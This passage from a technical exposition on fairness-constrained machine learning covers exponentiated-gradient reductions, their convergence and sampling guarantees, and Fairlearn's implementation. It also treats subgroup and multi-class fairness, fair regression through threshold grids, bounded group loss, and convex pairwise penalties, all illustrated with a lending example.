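Here $|\mathcal{K}|$ is the number of constraints, and $\rho$ is the furthest that any model's constraint value can lie from its limit. The proof rests on a known property of exponentiated gradient. Over $T$ rounds, the opponent's average payoff falls short of what the best fixed $\lambda$ would have earned by at most the right-hand side of the theorem, which we can call $R$. For any fixed $\lambda$ it follows that

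$$L(\hat Q_T, \lambda) = \frac1T\sum_t L(h_t, \lambda) \le \frac1T\sum_t L(h_t, \lambda_t) + R \le \frac1T\sum_t L(\hat Q_T, \lambda_t) + R = L(\hat Q_T, \hat\lambda_T) + R.$$

The two equalities hold because $L$ is linear. The first inequality is the property just described, and the second holds because each $h_t$ is the best response to $\lambda_t$. The opponent therefore cannot gain more than $R$ by switching from its average strategy. A similar chain of inequalities bounds the learner's gain.

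The first term of the bound shrinks as the rounds go on, but the second does not. A smaller step lowers this floor and slows the descent towards it. Setting $\eta = \nu/(2\rho^2 B)$ makes each term at most $\nu/2$ after $4\rho^2B^2\ln(|\mathcal{K}|+1)/\nu^2$ rounds. Under demographic parity $\rho$ is at most 2, so the limit is

$$\frac{16\,B^2 \ln(2|\mathcal{A}| + 1)}{\nu^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of groups. With two groups, $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.01$, this comes to about 26 million rounds. Doubling $B$ or halving $\nu$ quadruples it. Extra constraints matter far less because they enter through a logarithm. Equalized odds for two groups has eight constraints instead of four, which raises the limit by only 37%.

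With these settings, the step size is 0.000125. If the selection rates in the lending example stayed at 60% and 40%, the search would take about 1,000 rounds to move group $a$'s cut-off from 0.5 to 0.55.

### What the guarantees promise

Theorem 2 compares the returned predictor with $Q^\star$, the most accurate randomised predictor that satisfies the original constraints on the whole population. With high probability,

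$$\text{err}(\hat Q) \le \text{err}(Q^\star) + 2\nu + \tilde O(n^{-\alpha}),$$

$$(M\mu(\hat Q))_k \le c_k + \frac{1 + 2\nu}{B} + \sum_j |M_{k,j}|\,\tilde O(n_j^{-\alpha}) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The $\nu$ terms come from stopping before an exact equilibrium, and the division by $B$ comes from capping the multipliers. The remaining terms are sampling error, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_j$ is the number that enter the average $\mu_j$ (for instance, the members of group $a$), and $\tilde O$ omits constants and slowly growing factors. The exponent $\alpha$ is $1/2$ for most model classes, including linear models and neural networks.

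With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the optimisation part of the permitted violation is $1.02/10$, or about 0.10. The bank's original model exceeds its tolerance by only 0.09, so at these settings the theorem does not guarantee that the search will return a fairer model, even after 26 million rounds.

The proof contains a more useful inequality. At an approximate equilibrium, any predictor $Q$ that satisfies the constraints on the training data also satisfies

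$$B \times \text{largest excess violation of } \hat Q \;\le\; \widehat{\text{err}}(Q) - \widehat{\text{err}}(\hat Q) + 2\nu.$$

Agarwal and colleagues replace the difference in errors by 1, its largest possible value, but in practice the difference is much smaller. If a fair predictor has an error of 0.27 and no model has one below 0.24, the excess violation on the training data with $B = 10$ is at most $(0.03 + 0.02)/10 = 0.005$. A bank that loses little accuracy by being fair can therefore use a moderate $B$ without much risk of a large excess violation.

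Sampling error is harder to reduce. With the constants given in the appendix, the permitted violation for a group of 400 training examples grows by about 0.36 at 95% confidence, before counting the complexity of the model class. For a group of 40,000 it grows by 0.036. A small minority therefore gets the weakest guarantee, however many examples the other groups have. The theory also requires the bank to loosen its training tolerance by a similar margin, since a predictor that is fair in the population may look unfair in a small sample.

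Theorem 3 sets $B$ proportional to $n^\alpha$ and $\nu$ proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so that the optimisation error shrinks as fast as the sampling error. The number of rounds is then of order $\rho^2 n^{4\alpha}\ln|\mathcal{K}|$, which is quadratic in the size of the dataset when $\alpha = 1/2$. The theorem proves that the method approaches the best fair randomised predictor as the dataset grows, but running that many rounds would be infeasible on a dataset such as Adult.

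### The search in Fairlearn

Fairlearn runs at most 50 rounds by default. Its other defaults are `eps=0.01`, `eta0=2.0` and an automatic value for $\nu$. In an earlier version of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, $B$ is `1/eps`, or 100, and the initial step size is `eta0/B`, or 0.02. The threshold $\nu$ is proportional to the standard error of the first model's error rate. That standard error is about 0.002 for a model that is wrong on 15% of 36,000 examples. With $B = 100$ and $\nu = 0.002$, Theorem 1 would allow 64 billion rounds.

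The software can finish so much sooner partly because it takes far larger steps. In the lending example, a single update at Fairlearn's step size moves the cut-off in group $a$ from 0.5 to 0.58. If the gap fails to shrink, the program reduces the step. After each round, it also solves a small linear programme to find the best mixture of all the models trained so far, and it keeps this mixture if its gap is smaller than that of the plain average. The search therefore must find a few useful models but does not have to visit them in the right proportions. The stopping test also measures the actual gap, which may fall below $\nu$ long before the worst-case bound does.

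One run in a demonstration notebook for AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, called the base learner only 29 times. According to the notebook, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, the resulting predictor was 83.4% accurate, within three percentage points of plain logistic regression, and had lower average odds errors than plain logistic regression for both sex and race.

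A run that reaches the limit of 50 rounds returns the mixture with the smallest gap, even if that gap is above $\nu$. Fairlearn's stated guarantee is that the error is within twice this gap, called `best_gap`, of the best possible, and that the violation is at most `2*(eps + best_gap)`. A user who wants the guarantee has to check `best_gap` after training. The documentation still describes `eps` as the allowed violation, but since version 0.5.0 `eps` has only set the bound $B$, and users specify the permitted disparity in the constraint itself.

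### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the search on Adult, COMPAS, Law School and the Dutch census. They compared men with women on Adult and the Dutch census, and Black people with white people on COMPAS and Law School. In another experiment, they divided Adult into four groups by sex and race, with race reduced to white and non-white. They trained on a random 75% of each dataset, with logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees as oracles, and measured error and disparity on the remaining 25%. The tolerance ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, and each value produced one randomised predictor, so the results for the reduction form a curve.

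The baselines were an unconstrained model and the post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro. The demographic parity experiments also included Kamiran and Calders' reweighting and relabelling. Relabelling handles only two groups, so it was left out of the four-group experiment.

Disparity varied much more than accuracy did. Nearly every method removed most of the disparity with little increase in error, except on the Dutch census, where the relative increase was largest. The reduction matched or beat every baseline within statistical uncertainty. Post-processing came closest. Its disparities were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its error was sometimes higher than the reduction's at a similar disparity. It also produced only one point on the trade-off curve between error and disparity, whereas the reduction let the user choose among several.

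Agarwal and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that trains one model for each point on a grid of multiplier values and returns a single model. On the training data it sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities, but on the test data it did almost exactly as well as the full search. The grid gains dimensions as the number of groups grows, which makes it impractical. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

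The design of the experiments limits what these results show in two ways. Every method received the protected attribute as an input, because post-processing needs it at prediction time. This made the comparison even, but it left out models that are not allowed to use the attribute, where the reduction has its clearest advantage. The baselines also included no method based on a convex penalty or constraint. Agarwal and colleagues criticise such methods in their introduction for restricting the user to particular model families and guaranteeing fairness only under strong assumptions about the data, but their experiments do not test which approach is more accurate at a given disparity.

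### Many overlapping groups

The original search protects only the groups that the user lists. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show how a model can satisfy a fairness constraint for every listed group and still discriminate. Suppose a population is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model approves all the Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. The model satisfies demographic parity for race and for gender separately, because it approves half of each race and half of each gender.

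One remedy is to add the combinations to the list, but 20 yes/no attributes already define more than a million of them. Kearns and colleagues instead describe the subgroups by a class of rules over the protected attributes, such as all linear rules, and limit the unfairness of every subgroup $g$ in the class. For false positive rates the condition is

$$P[g = 1, Y = 0] \times \big|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}(g)\big| \le \gamma,$$

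where $\text{FPR}(g)$ is the rate within the subgroup. Weighting by size keeps the condition measurable from a sample, but it leaves small subgroups exposed. With $\gamma = 0.005$, a subgroup that supplies 10% of the population as true negatives may differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points, and one that supplies 1% may differ by 50.

Exponentiated gradient updates one multiplier per constraint in every round, which is impractical with millions of constraints. Kearns and colleagues replace the opponent with an auditor that looks for the most mistreated subgroup. This search is a classification problem in which the auditor predicts the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the model approves half of all applicants and some rule predicts its decisions correctly 60% of the time, that rule or its opposite picks out a subgroup with an unfairness of at least 0.05.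 A second oracle can therefore do the auditing. Kearns and colleagues also prove that auditing is as hard as a standard learning problem that, even for simple rules, has no efficient general solution, so in practice this oracle has to be a heuristic.

They give two algorithms. In the first, the learner adds random noise to the accumulated costs before each choice and the auditor gives a best reply, which provably converges in a polynomial number of rounds. In the second, called fictitious play, each player replies to the other's average past behaviour. Each round takes less computation and uses no random noise, but the proof guarantees convergence only in the limit.

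Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) followed up with *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, which tested fictitious play on four datasets, with linear rules for both players and linear regression as a heuristic oracle. On the Law School dataset, it converged within thousands of rounds. On Adult, which they had cut to 2,021 records to balance the labels, the error was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, which they attribute to the imperfect oracles. The intermediate models still offered a range of trade-offs between error and unfairness.

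On Communities and Crime, subgroup unfairness fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 12% to 16%. Kearns and colleagues checked that the heuristic auditor was not missing the worst cases. They reduced the protected attributes to two so that they could examine a grid of 400 subgroups directly. The largest unfairness among them fell from 0.028 to less than 0.0028 over 1,301 rounds. The first model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly Black ones. By round 7 mostly Black communities had the higher false positive rate, and by round 13 the pattern had reversed again.

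They also ran a version of the method of Agarwal and colleagues that protected one attribute at a time. It did well on those attributes, but on three of the four datasets it left much more subgroup unfairness than the subgroup algorithm did. On the fourth, Law School, the two were nearly equal. In a few places the simpler method did slightly better, which could not happen with exact oracles. All of these figures come from the training data, and they are weak evidence about fairness towards new people because the class of subgroups is very large and the smallest dataset has only 396 records.

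### More classes and several definitions at once

Many decisions have more than two outcomes, such as a low, medium or high credit limit. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the search to these cases by requiring equal prediction rates for every class. With two groups and five classes, demographic parity then has 20 inequalities and equalized odds has 100. The convergence bound grows much more slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of inequalities. The paper's version of the theorem also allows for an imperfect oracle. If each model the oracle returns is within $\tau$ of the best reply, the final gap grows by at most $\tau$.

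That allowance matters because the conversion to one label and one weight is exact only for two classes. With three, one wrong answer may be worse than the other. Suppose the method scores an applicant's three classes at 1, 0.9 and −1. It labels the example with the first class and gives it a weight of 1. The learner then treats the second and third classes as equally bad, even though the second scores almost as high as the first.

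Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, avoid this loss of information. Their method, OptFair, includes the cost of every class in a weighted cross-entropy loss, the usual multi-class version of logistic loss. They prove that minimising this loss gives the optimal decisions for the current multipliers if the model is flexible enough. Their bound on the violation contains the term $(1 + 2\rho)/B$, where $\rho$ now denotes the optimisation gap, so the cap $B$ on the multipliers has the same effect as in the original theorem. OptFair updates one model by gradient steps between changes to the multipliers instead of retraining from scratch.

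Boubekraoui and colleagues also combine demographic parity and equalized odds in a single set of constraints. The two definitions conflict when base rates differ, so the combination depends on a tolerance, which they set at 0.05. They tested it on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with logistic regression as the base learner. The original search did best on whichever definition it targeted, but when it targeted demographic parity on Adult, it made both measures of error-rate disparity worse than in the unconstrained model. The combined version reduced all three measured disparities on all three datasets. It was not a better compromise overall, since it was on the accuracy-fairness frontier in 7 of 9 comparisons, against 8 for equalized odds alone and 6 for demographic parity alone.

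The extended search reduced disparity on all seven multi-class datasets, by up to 92%. In 90.5% of comparisons, at least one version beat plain logistic regression on both disparity and F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Accuracy fell mainly on the two datasets with the most classes. The choice of datasets weakens the result somewhat, since one is about wine quality and treats wine type as the protected attribute.

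The results also depended on the base learner. With logistic regression, at least one version of the search beat DEMV, a method that resamples the training data, in most comparisons. DEMV performed best with random forests, while the search performed best with boosted trees. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that random forests respond too coarsely to small changes in the weights. Training took 6 to 10 seconds on a laptop, compared with about 2 seconds for logistic regression alone.

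Zhang and colleagues report that their method achieves better combinations of accuracy and fairness than four other training-time methods on Adult, ACSIncome, a Brazilian exam dataset and a collection of face images. They left out the original reduction because it handles only two classes. Neither team tested its multi-class method against the other's.

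## Reductions for real-valued predictions

The exponentiated-gradient search keeps one multiplier for each constraint, so it needs a finite list of constraints. Demographic parity for a score requires equal selection rates at every cut-off between 0 and 1, which gives infinitely many constraints. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues solve this by rounding scores to a grid and treating each grid point as a separate yes/no decision. Regression then becomes cost-sensitive classification, and the search applies almost unchanged.

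The method requires the loss to lie between 0 and 1 and to change by no more than the label or the prediction changes. Half the squared error, $\ell(y,u) = (y-u)^2/2$, meets these requirements when labels and scores lie between 0 and 1, and logistic loss meets them after rescaling. The bank may also give each group its own tolerance $\varepsilon_a$.

### A grid of thresholds

The method uses the thresholds $1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$ for some whole number $N$ and rounds each score down to the nearest multiple of $1/N$. With $N = 4$, the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 then selects the same people as a cut-off of 0.75, because nobody has a rounded score in between. Four thresholds therefore cover every cut-off the bank could choose. With two groups and 40 thresholds, parity becomes 160 inequalities, one for each combination of group,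 threshold and direction.

The best fair predictor on the grid has an expected loss at most $1/N$ higher than the best fair predictor of any kind. Rounding down the scores of a predictor that satisfies parity at every threshold shows this. No score moves by more than $1/N$, so nobody's loss rises by more than $1/N$. The rounded predictor is still fair, because the share of a group whose rounded score is at least 0.5 equals the share whose original score was at least 0.5, and the same holds at every other threshold.

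With 40 thresholds, this limit is 0.025, which is large compared with many losses. For example, a prediction that is off by 0.2 has a loss of only 0.02. The actual effect is usually much smaller than the limit, because squared error changes slowly near the label. If that prediction is too low and rounding lowers it by another 0.025, its loss rises by about 0.005.

The fairness guarantee holds only for the rounded scores. Suppose everyone in group $a$ scores 0.51 and everyone in group $b$ scores 0.74. On the grid of four, both scores round down to 0.5, so parity holds exactly. If the bank applied a cut-off of 0.6 to the original scores, it would approve all of group $b$ and nobody in group $a$. A finer grid leaves less room for such gaps. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, trained models on Law School and Communities and Crime with a grid of 40 equal intervals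 and found that disparity measured on the grid was close to the exact disparity over all cut-offs.

Even a finite list of constraints can be hard to satisfy. Deza and colleagues point out that finding a single linear model that satisfies parity is NP-hard, even with one threshold and no loss to minimise, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. As before, the reduction avoids this obstacle by mixing models at random and leaving the hard counting problem to the oracle.

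Methods that adjust a trained model's outputs also use grids. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) restricts predictions to a uniform grid, where adding points allows more accurate predictions but also adds constraints. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) make the grid part of the fairness definition. They require parity only at chosen score thresholds or quantile levels, because full parity can substantially reduce accuracy in regression. For instance, a bank that sorts applicants into four interest-rate bands uses only three cut-offs and may not need parity at any others. Charpentier and colleagues also prove that the loss due to discretisation vanishes as the grid becomes finer.

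### From one score to N yes/no questions

A score on the grid is equivalent to a set of answers to the question "is the score at least $z$?", with one question for each threshold. A score of 0.6 gives yes at 0.25 and 0.5 and no at 0.75 and 1. The reduction turns each person into $N$ classification examples, one per threshold, and gives each a cost for answering yes instead of no:

$$c(y,z) = N\left[\ell\!\left(y, z + \tfrac{1}{2N}\right) - \ell\!\left(y, z - \tfrac{1}{2N}\right)\right].$$

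The bracket compares the loss in the middle of the grid cell just above $z$ with the loss in the middle of the cell just below it. A negative cost means that moving up a cell brings the prediction closer to the label. Take the loss $(y-u)^2/2$, a grid of four and a person whose label is 0.5:

| Threshold $z$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the cell below | 0.0703 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0703 |
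| Loss in the cell above | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0703 | 0.1250 |
| Cost of yes | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.219 |

The cost at $z = 1$ does not follow the pattern because predictions cannot exceed 1. The midpoint of the cell above would be 1.125, so the method uses the loss at 1 instead. Without this cap, the last cost would be 0.5.

A prediction of 0.6 has costs of −0.25 and 0 for its two yes answers and no cost for its two no answers, so the average over the four questions is −0.0625. In the discretised problem, a prediction of 0.6 has the loss at the middle of its cell, 0.0078, and a prediction of 0 has a loss of 0.0703. The difference is also exactly −0.0625. The average cost always equals this difference in loss, because adding up the costs of the yes answers cancels every intermediate loss and leaves only the last one minus the first. Minimising the average classification cost therefore also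 minimises the discretised regression loss.

The fairness constraints carry over as well. The share of group $a$ with a score of at least $z$ is the share of yes answers to question $z$ in that group, so parity for the score is ordinary demographic parity for each of the $N$ questions. Every group now has a net multiplier $\lambda_{a,z}$ at every threshold, and the cost of yes becomes

$$c_\lambda(y,a,z) = c(y,z) + N\Big(\frac{\lambda_{a,z}}{p_a} - \sum_{a'}\lambda_{a',z}\Big).$$

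The term in parentheses is the adjustment $\delta_a$ from the classification reduction, computed separately at each threshold. The factor $N$ appears because each question contributes only $1/N$ of a person's loss, while each constraint applies in full at its own threshold.

Suppose again that group $a$ supplies 60% of the data and group $b$ 40%. A net multiplier of 0.03 for group $a$ at the threshold 0.5, with all others at zero, adds 0.08 to the cost of yes in group $a$ and subtracts 0.12 in group $b$, at that threshold only. The average cost for someone with a label of 0.5 then depends on their score as follows:

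| Score | No multiplier | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to below 0.5 | −0.0625 | **−0.0625** | −0.0625 |
| 0.5 to below 0.75 | −0.0625 | −0.0425 | **−0.0925** |
| 0.75 to below 1 | 0 | 0.0200 | −0.0300 |
| 1 | 0.0547 | 0.0747 | 0.0247 |

The two middle ranges are equally good without the multiplier. Adding it puts the best score below 0.5 for a member of group $a$ and above 0.5 for a member of group $b$, although both have the same label.

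### Three oracles

In every round, the learner must find the model with the lowest average adjusted cost. Agarwal and colleagues give three ways to do this with standard learning methods.

The first uses a cost-sensitive classifier on all the threshold questions. It follows the derivation exactly, but it turns $n$ people into $nN$ examples. Half of the Law School data with 40 thresholds gives about 413,000 examples, and in theory the number of thresholds should grow with the data. The classifier must also compare a single score $f(x)$ for each person with every threshold, since otherwise it could output yes at 0.75 and no at 0.5. Off-the-shelf classifiers may not work this way, but developers can usually adapt learners trained by gradient steps, such as logistic regression and neural networks.

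The second way calls a least-squares learner on only $n$ examples. For each person, the wrapper finds the score with the lowest adjusted cost and uses it as the target $U_i$ in place of the label. The learner then minimises $\sum_i (U_i - f(X_i))^2$. In the example above, two people with a label of 0.5 could have different targets, 0.25 in group $a$ and 0.5 in group $b$. Preparing the targets takes little time because they depend only on a person's group and rounded label. The method rounds labels to at most $2N$ values, so with two groups and 40 thresholds the wrapper computes at most 6,400 adjusted costs, whatever the size of the dataset.

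The third way uses a learner for the original loss, such as logistic regression. It represents each of the same targets with two weighted copies of the person's record. For a target probability of 0.3, one copy has the label 1 and a weight of 0.3, and the other has the label 0 and a weight of 0.7. The logistic loss over the two copies is lowest when the prediction is 0.3. The same construction works for other convex losses whenever two suitable labels exist.

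| Oracle | Training examples | Solves the learner's problem | Seconds per call, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-sensitive classification | $nN$ | Exactly, if the classifier is exact | 18.94 |
| Least squares | $n$ | Heuristically | 3.48 |
| Original loss (logistic) | $2n$ | Heuristically | 3.62 |

Agarwal and colleagues measured these times on 1,000 Law School examples. Tree ensembles took about as long as linear models with the two faster oracles.

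The two faster oracles are heuristics because a target records where the adjusted cost is lowest but not how quickly it rises on either side. For the member of group $a$ in the example, a score one cell too high adds 0.02 to the average cost, and one cell too low adds 0.0625. Squared distance from the target does not reproduce this difference. Small multipliers may also have no effect. For a person with a label of 1, the four costs are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and −0.03. Adding 0.08 at the threshold 0.5 changes the second cost to −0.42, but the best score is still 1, so the least-squares problem does not change. The cost-sensitive version would reduce the weight at that threshold from 0.5 to 0.42.

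The exact method is also approximate in practice. Agarwal and colleagues implemented it for linear models by minimising weighted hinge loss as a surrogate for weighted error.

Repeated calls make the procedure slow even with small datasets. When Deza and colleagues ran the reduction for linear regression, it took an average of 191 seconds on Communities and Crime and almost 24 minutes on the full Law School data. Training on Law School took about 10 minutes with a tolerance of 0.5 and 37 minutes with a stricter tolerance of 0.01. Measuring disparity is a small part of the work, because sorting each group's scores once per model is enough to compute the selection rates at all the thresholds.

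### Guarantees for scores

The earlier convergence theorem carries over with a longer list of constraints. The search stops after at most

$$\frac{16B^2\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|N + 1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds, where $B$ is again the cap on the multipliers and $\nu$ the stopping threshold. For two groups, 40 thresholds raise the number of constraints from 4 to 160 but only triple this limit. With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the limit is 81 million rounds. The returned predictor's discretised training loss is within $2\nu$ of the best possible, and its disparity exceeds the training tolerance by at most $(2 + 2\nu)/B$. The classification bound had a 1 in place of the first 2. It doubles because the costs now range from −1 to 1.

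Additional thresholds also have little effect on sampling error. For a group of 400 training examples, the sampling margin at 95% confidence, before counting the complexity of the model class, is about 0.26 with one threshold and 0.31 with 40. The complexity term matters more. It depends on the class of yes/no rules that the scores produce at different thresholds, which is richer than the class of scores itself. Agarwal and colleagues believe this dependence is unavoidable for the fairness part of the guarantee.

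As in classification, the predictor approaches the best fair randomised predictor as the dataset grows, provided that $N$ now grows along with $B$, in proportion to $\sqrt n$ for standard model classes. The error from the grid is then no larger than the error from the limited sample, up to logarithmic factors. These guarantees also assume an exact oracle, so they do not cover the least-squares and logistic heuristics.

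### Bounded group loss

A ceiling on each group's average loss is much simpler to enforce, because the constraint uses the same loss as the objective. The method needs no grid and no threshold questions. With a multiplier $\lambda_a \ge 0$ for each group, the learner's problem is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda_{A_i}}{p_{A_i}}\Big)\,\ell(Y_i, f(X_i)).$$

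This is ordinary training in which everyone in group $a$ has weight $1 + \lambda_a/p_a$. In the earlier example, the average loss was 0.08 in group $a$ and 0.20 in group $b$, and the ceiling was 0.15. If group $b$ supplies 40% of the data and its multiplier reaches 0.2, its members have weight 1.5, while members of group $a$ keep weight 1. The weights are always positive and the labels never change. For a linear model with squared loss, standard software solves the weighted problem exactly if the predictions stay between 0 and 1. The guarantees for this method therefore match what the software does much more closely than the guarantees for parity do.

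The search is the same as before, but with one constraint per group. For two groups, with $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the limit on the number of rounds is 4.4 million, about a twentieth of the limit for parity with 40 thresholds.

A constant score always satisfies parity, but bounded group loss may be impossible to satisfy. If no model in the class predicts group $b$ with a loss below 0.15, the constraint stays violated and the multiplier for group $b$ rises towards the cap $B$. With a cap of 10, members of group $b$ would have a weight of up to 26. The search still converges, but to a model that breaks the ceiling. The algorithm therefore checks each group's training loss at the end and returns nothing if any loss exceeds its ceiling by more than $(1 + 2\nu)/B$.

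If the algorithm returns no model, then with high probability no mixture of models in the class can meet the ceiling on the whole population. A returned model is weaker evidence, because the final check can be lax. With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the permitted excess is 0.102, so a model with a group loss of 0.25 could pass under a ceiling of 0.15. The bank's original model, with a loss of 0.20 in group $b$, would pass. Reducing the permitted excess to 0.01 requires raising the cap $B$ to about 100, which makes the limit on the number of rounds 100 times as large.

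A bank that does not know which ceiling is realistic can lower it step by step until the algorithm returns nothing. This approximately minimises the loss of the worst-off group, a goal known as max-min fairness. Fairlearn implements the ceiling in the class `BoundedGroupLoss`, which takes a loss and an upper bound. For regression, its guide describes a simpler version of the algorithm that tries a grid of multipliers instead of searching for them.

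### The 2019 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the parity algorithm but not the one for bounded group loss. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Loss | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Probability of an income above 50,000 dollars | Logistic | Men and women |
| Law School | Grade average | Squared | White and non-white students |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | Squared | Majority-white and other communities |

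They also drew random samples of 2,000 records from Adult and Law School, which made five datasets. They split each one equally into training and test data, fixed the grid at 40 thresholds and ran the search with a range of tolerances. They kept the resulting predictors that were on the accuracy-fairness frontier of the training data and evaluated them on the test data.

The cost-sensitive oracle ran only on the three small datasets because of its size. The other two oracles used linear models and tree ensembles, and the logistic oracle was used only on Adult. The tree ensembles overfitted the small datasets heavily, so Agarwal and colleagues report tree-ensemble results only for the full versions of Adult and Law School.

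All versions of the reduction lowered disparity substantially, mostly with little increase in loss. The exception was the Communities and Crime dataset, where accuracy and parity conflicted more clearly. Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating such a conflict as a reason to examine data quality for each group. The faster heuristics mostly achieved trade-offs as good as those of the cost-sensitive oracle.

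On the squared-loss tasks, the reduction beat a baseline from *Impartial Predictive Modeling* (Johnson, Foster and Stine, 2016) on all three datasets. The baseline is the linear model with the lowest squared error among those whose predictions have zero correlation with the protected attribute. On the Law School training data, it was not on the accuracy-fairness frontier.

However, the experiment favoured the reduction because it measured disparity as the largest gap between cumulative distributions, which the reduction constrains directly and the baseline does not. The baseline constrains correlation, and with two groups, zero correlation means that both have the same average score, which is the mean parity condition from the first section. The result therefore shows that constraining averages is a poor way to obtain parity at every cut-off, but not that the baseline is worse at equalising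 averages.

Johnson and colleagues also had a different aim. They distinguish legitimate covariates, such as education and credit history, from suspect ones, such as an applicant's address, and object to measures that count every difference between group averages as discrimination. The zero-correlation model is only one of several estimates, each based on different assumptions about which covariates are legitimate.

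For the logistic tasks, the regression reduction was compared with the 2018 classification reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, using the same logistic learners. The classification reduction did slightly better on both versions of Adult, and the difference was statistically significant on the full dataset. This is surprising because the classification reduction enforces parity only at a predicted-probability cut-off of 50%, while the experiment measured the worst violation over all cut-offs.

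Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to their least-squares and logistic heuristics, which can lose a lot of information on Adult. The labels have two values and the experiment compares two groups, so in any round the learner receives only four distinct targets, one for each combination of label and group. The search, however, adjusts 80 net multipliers, one for each group at each of the 40 thresholds. Each person's total weight also stays the same, however strong the preference for the target is. The classification reduction also passes on only four combinations of label and weight, but its conversion is exact, and its weights respond to every change in the multipliers. Those weights probably also help at other cut-offs, because they tend to move a group's scores up or down together.

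The choice of oracle also mattered on Adult, where the results suggest that a learner for the original task's loss is preferable to one for a different loss, so logistic regression is a better choice than least squares for predicting probabilities. The cost-sensitive oracle avoids the loss of information, but Agarwal and colleagues ran it only on the 2,000-record sample of Adult, where the regression reduction's disadvantage was not statistically significant. Their experiments therefore don't show whether an exact oracle would have eliminated that disadvantage on the full dataset.

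## Convex penalties on pairs of people from different groups

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) adds one convex penalty term to the loss of an ordinary linear or logistic regression. A standard solver then finds the best single model for any given penalty weight, without the grid of thresholds, repeated calls to a learner or random mixture of models that the regression reduction needs.

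The penalty compares pairs of people, one from each group. It grows with the difference between the model's predictions for them and counts a pair more heavily when their true outcomes are close. For example, if a bank's model gives two borrowers very different scores, the penalty is high when they repaid the same share of their loans and low when one repaid everything and the other almost nothing.

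This weighting also avoids a problem with equalized odds. In a regression dataset, each label may occur only once, so there may be no two people with the same label to compare. The weighting instead uses pairs with similar labels as the closest substitute.

### Individual, group and hybrid penalties

Let $s_i = \theta^\top x_i$ be the linear score of person $i$, and let groups 1 and 2 contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ people. The individual penalty squares the difference within each pair and then averages:

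$$P_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i \in \text{group 1}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{group 2}} d(y_i, y_j)\,(s_i - s_j)^2.$$

The weight $d(y_i, y_j)$ is never negative and falls as the two labels move apart. For real-valued outcomes, Berk and colleagues rescale the labels to a standard deviation of 1 and use $d = e^{-(y_i - y_j)^2}$. The weight is then 1 for identical labels, 0.37 for labels one standard deviation apart, and 0.02 for labels two standard deviations apart. For yes/no outcomes the weight is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they differ.

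The group penalty averages first and squares afterwards:

$$P_{\text{group}} = \Big(\frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i \in \text{group 1}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{group 2}} d(y_i, y_j)\,(s_i - s_j)\Big)^2.$$

Suppose a model predicts 0.5 and 0.7 for the two people in group 1 and 0.6 for both people in group 2, and every pair has a weight of 1. There are four pairs:

| Pairs | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
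| 0.5 with 0.6 (twice) | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 with 0.6 (twice) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average over all four | 0 | 0.01 |

The individual penalty is 0.01. The group penalty is 0, because the low prediction for one member of group 1 cancels the high prediction for the other.

For yes/no outcomes, Berk and colleagues add a hybrid penalty, which allows cancelling only among people with the same label. Since all matching pairs have a weight of 1, it reduces to a comparison of average scores:

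$$P_{\text{hybrid}} = (\bar s_{1,1} - \bar s_{2,1})^2 + (\bar s_{1,0} - \bar s_{2,0})^2,$$

where $\bar s_{g,y}$ is the average score of people in group $g$ with label $y$. In the lending example with 100 applicants per group, suppose repayers in group $a$ score 0.1 higher on average than repayers in group $b$, while defaulters in group $a$ score 0.1 lower than defaulters in group $b$. The hybrid penalty is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. The group penalty is 0, because there are 2,400 pairs of repayers and 2,400 pairs of defaulters, and their differences cancel.

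All three penalties are convex for linear scores. The difference $s_i - s_j = \theta^\top(x_i - x_j)$ is linear in $\theta$, and the square of a linear function is convex. The individual penalty is a sum of such squares with nonnegative weights that do not depend on $\theta$, so it is convex too. In the group penalty, the weighted average of the differences is linear, so its square is convex. The hybrid penalty is a sum of two such squares. Squared loss and logistic loss are also convex, so the whole objective is convex with either one.

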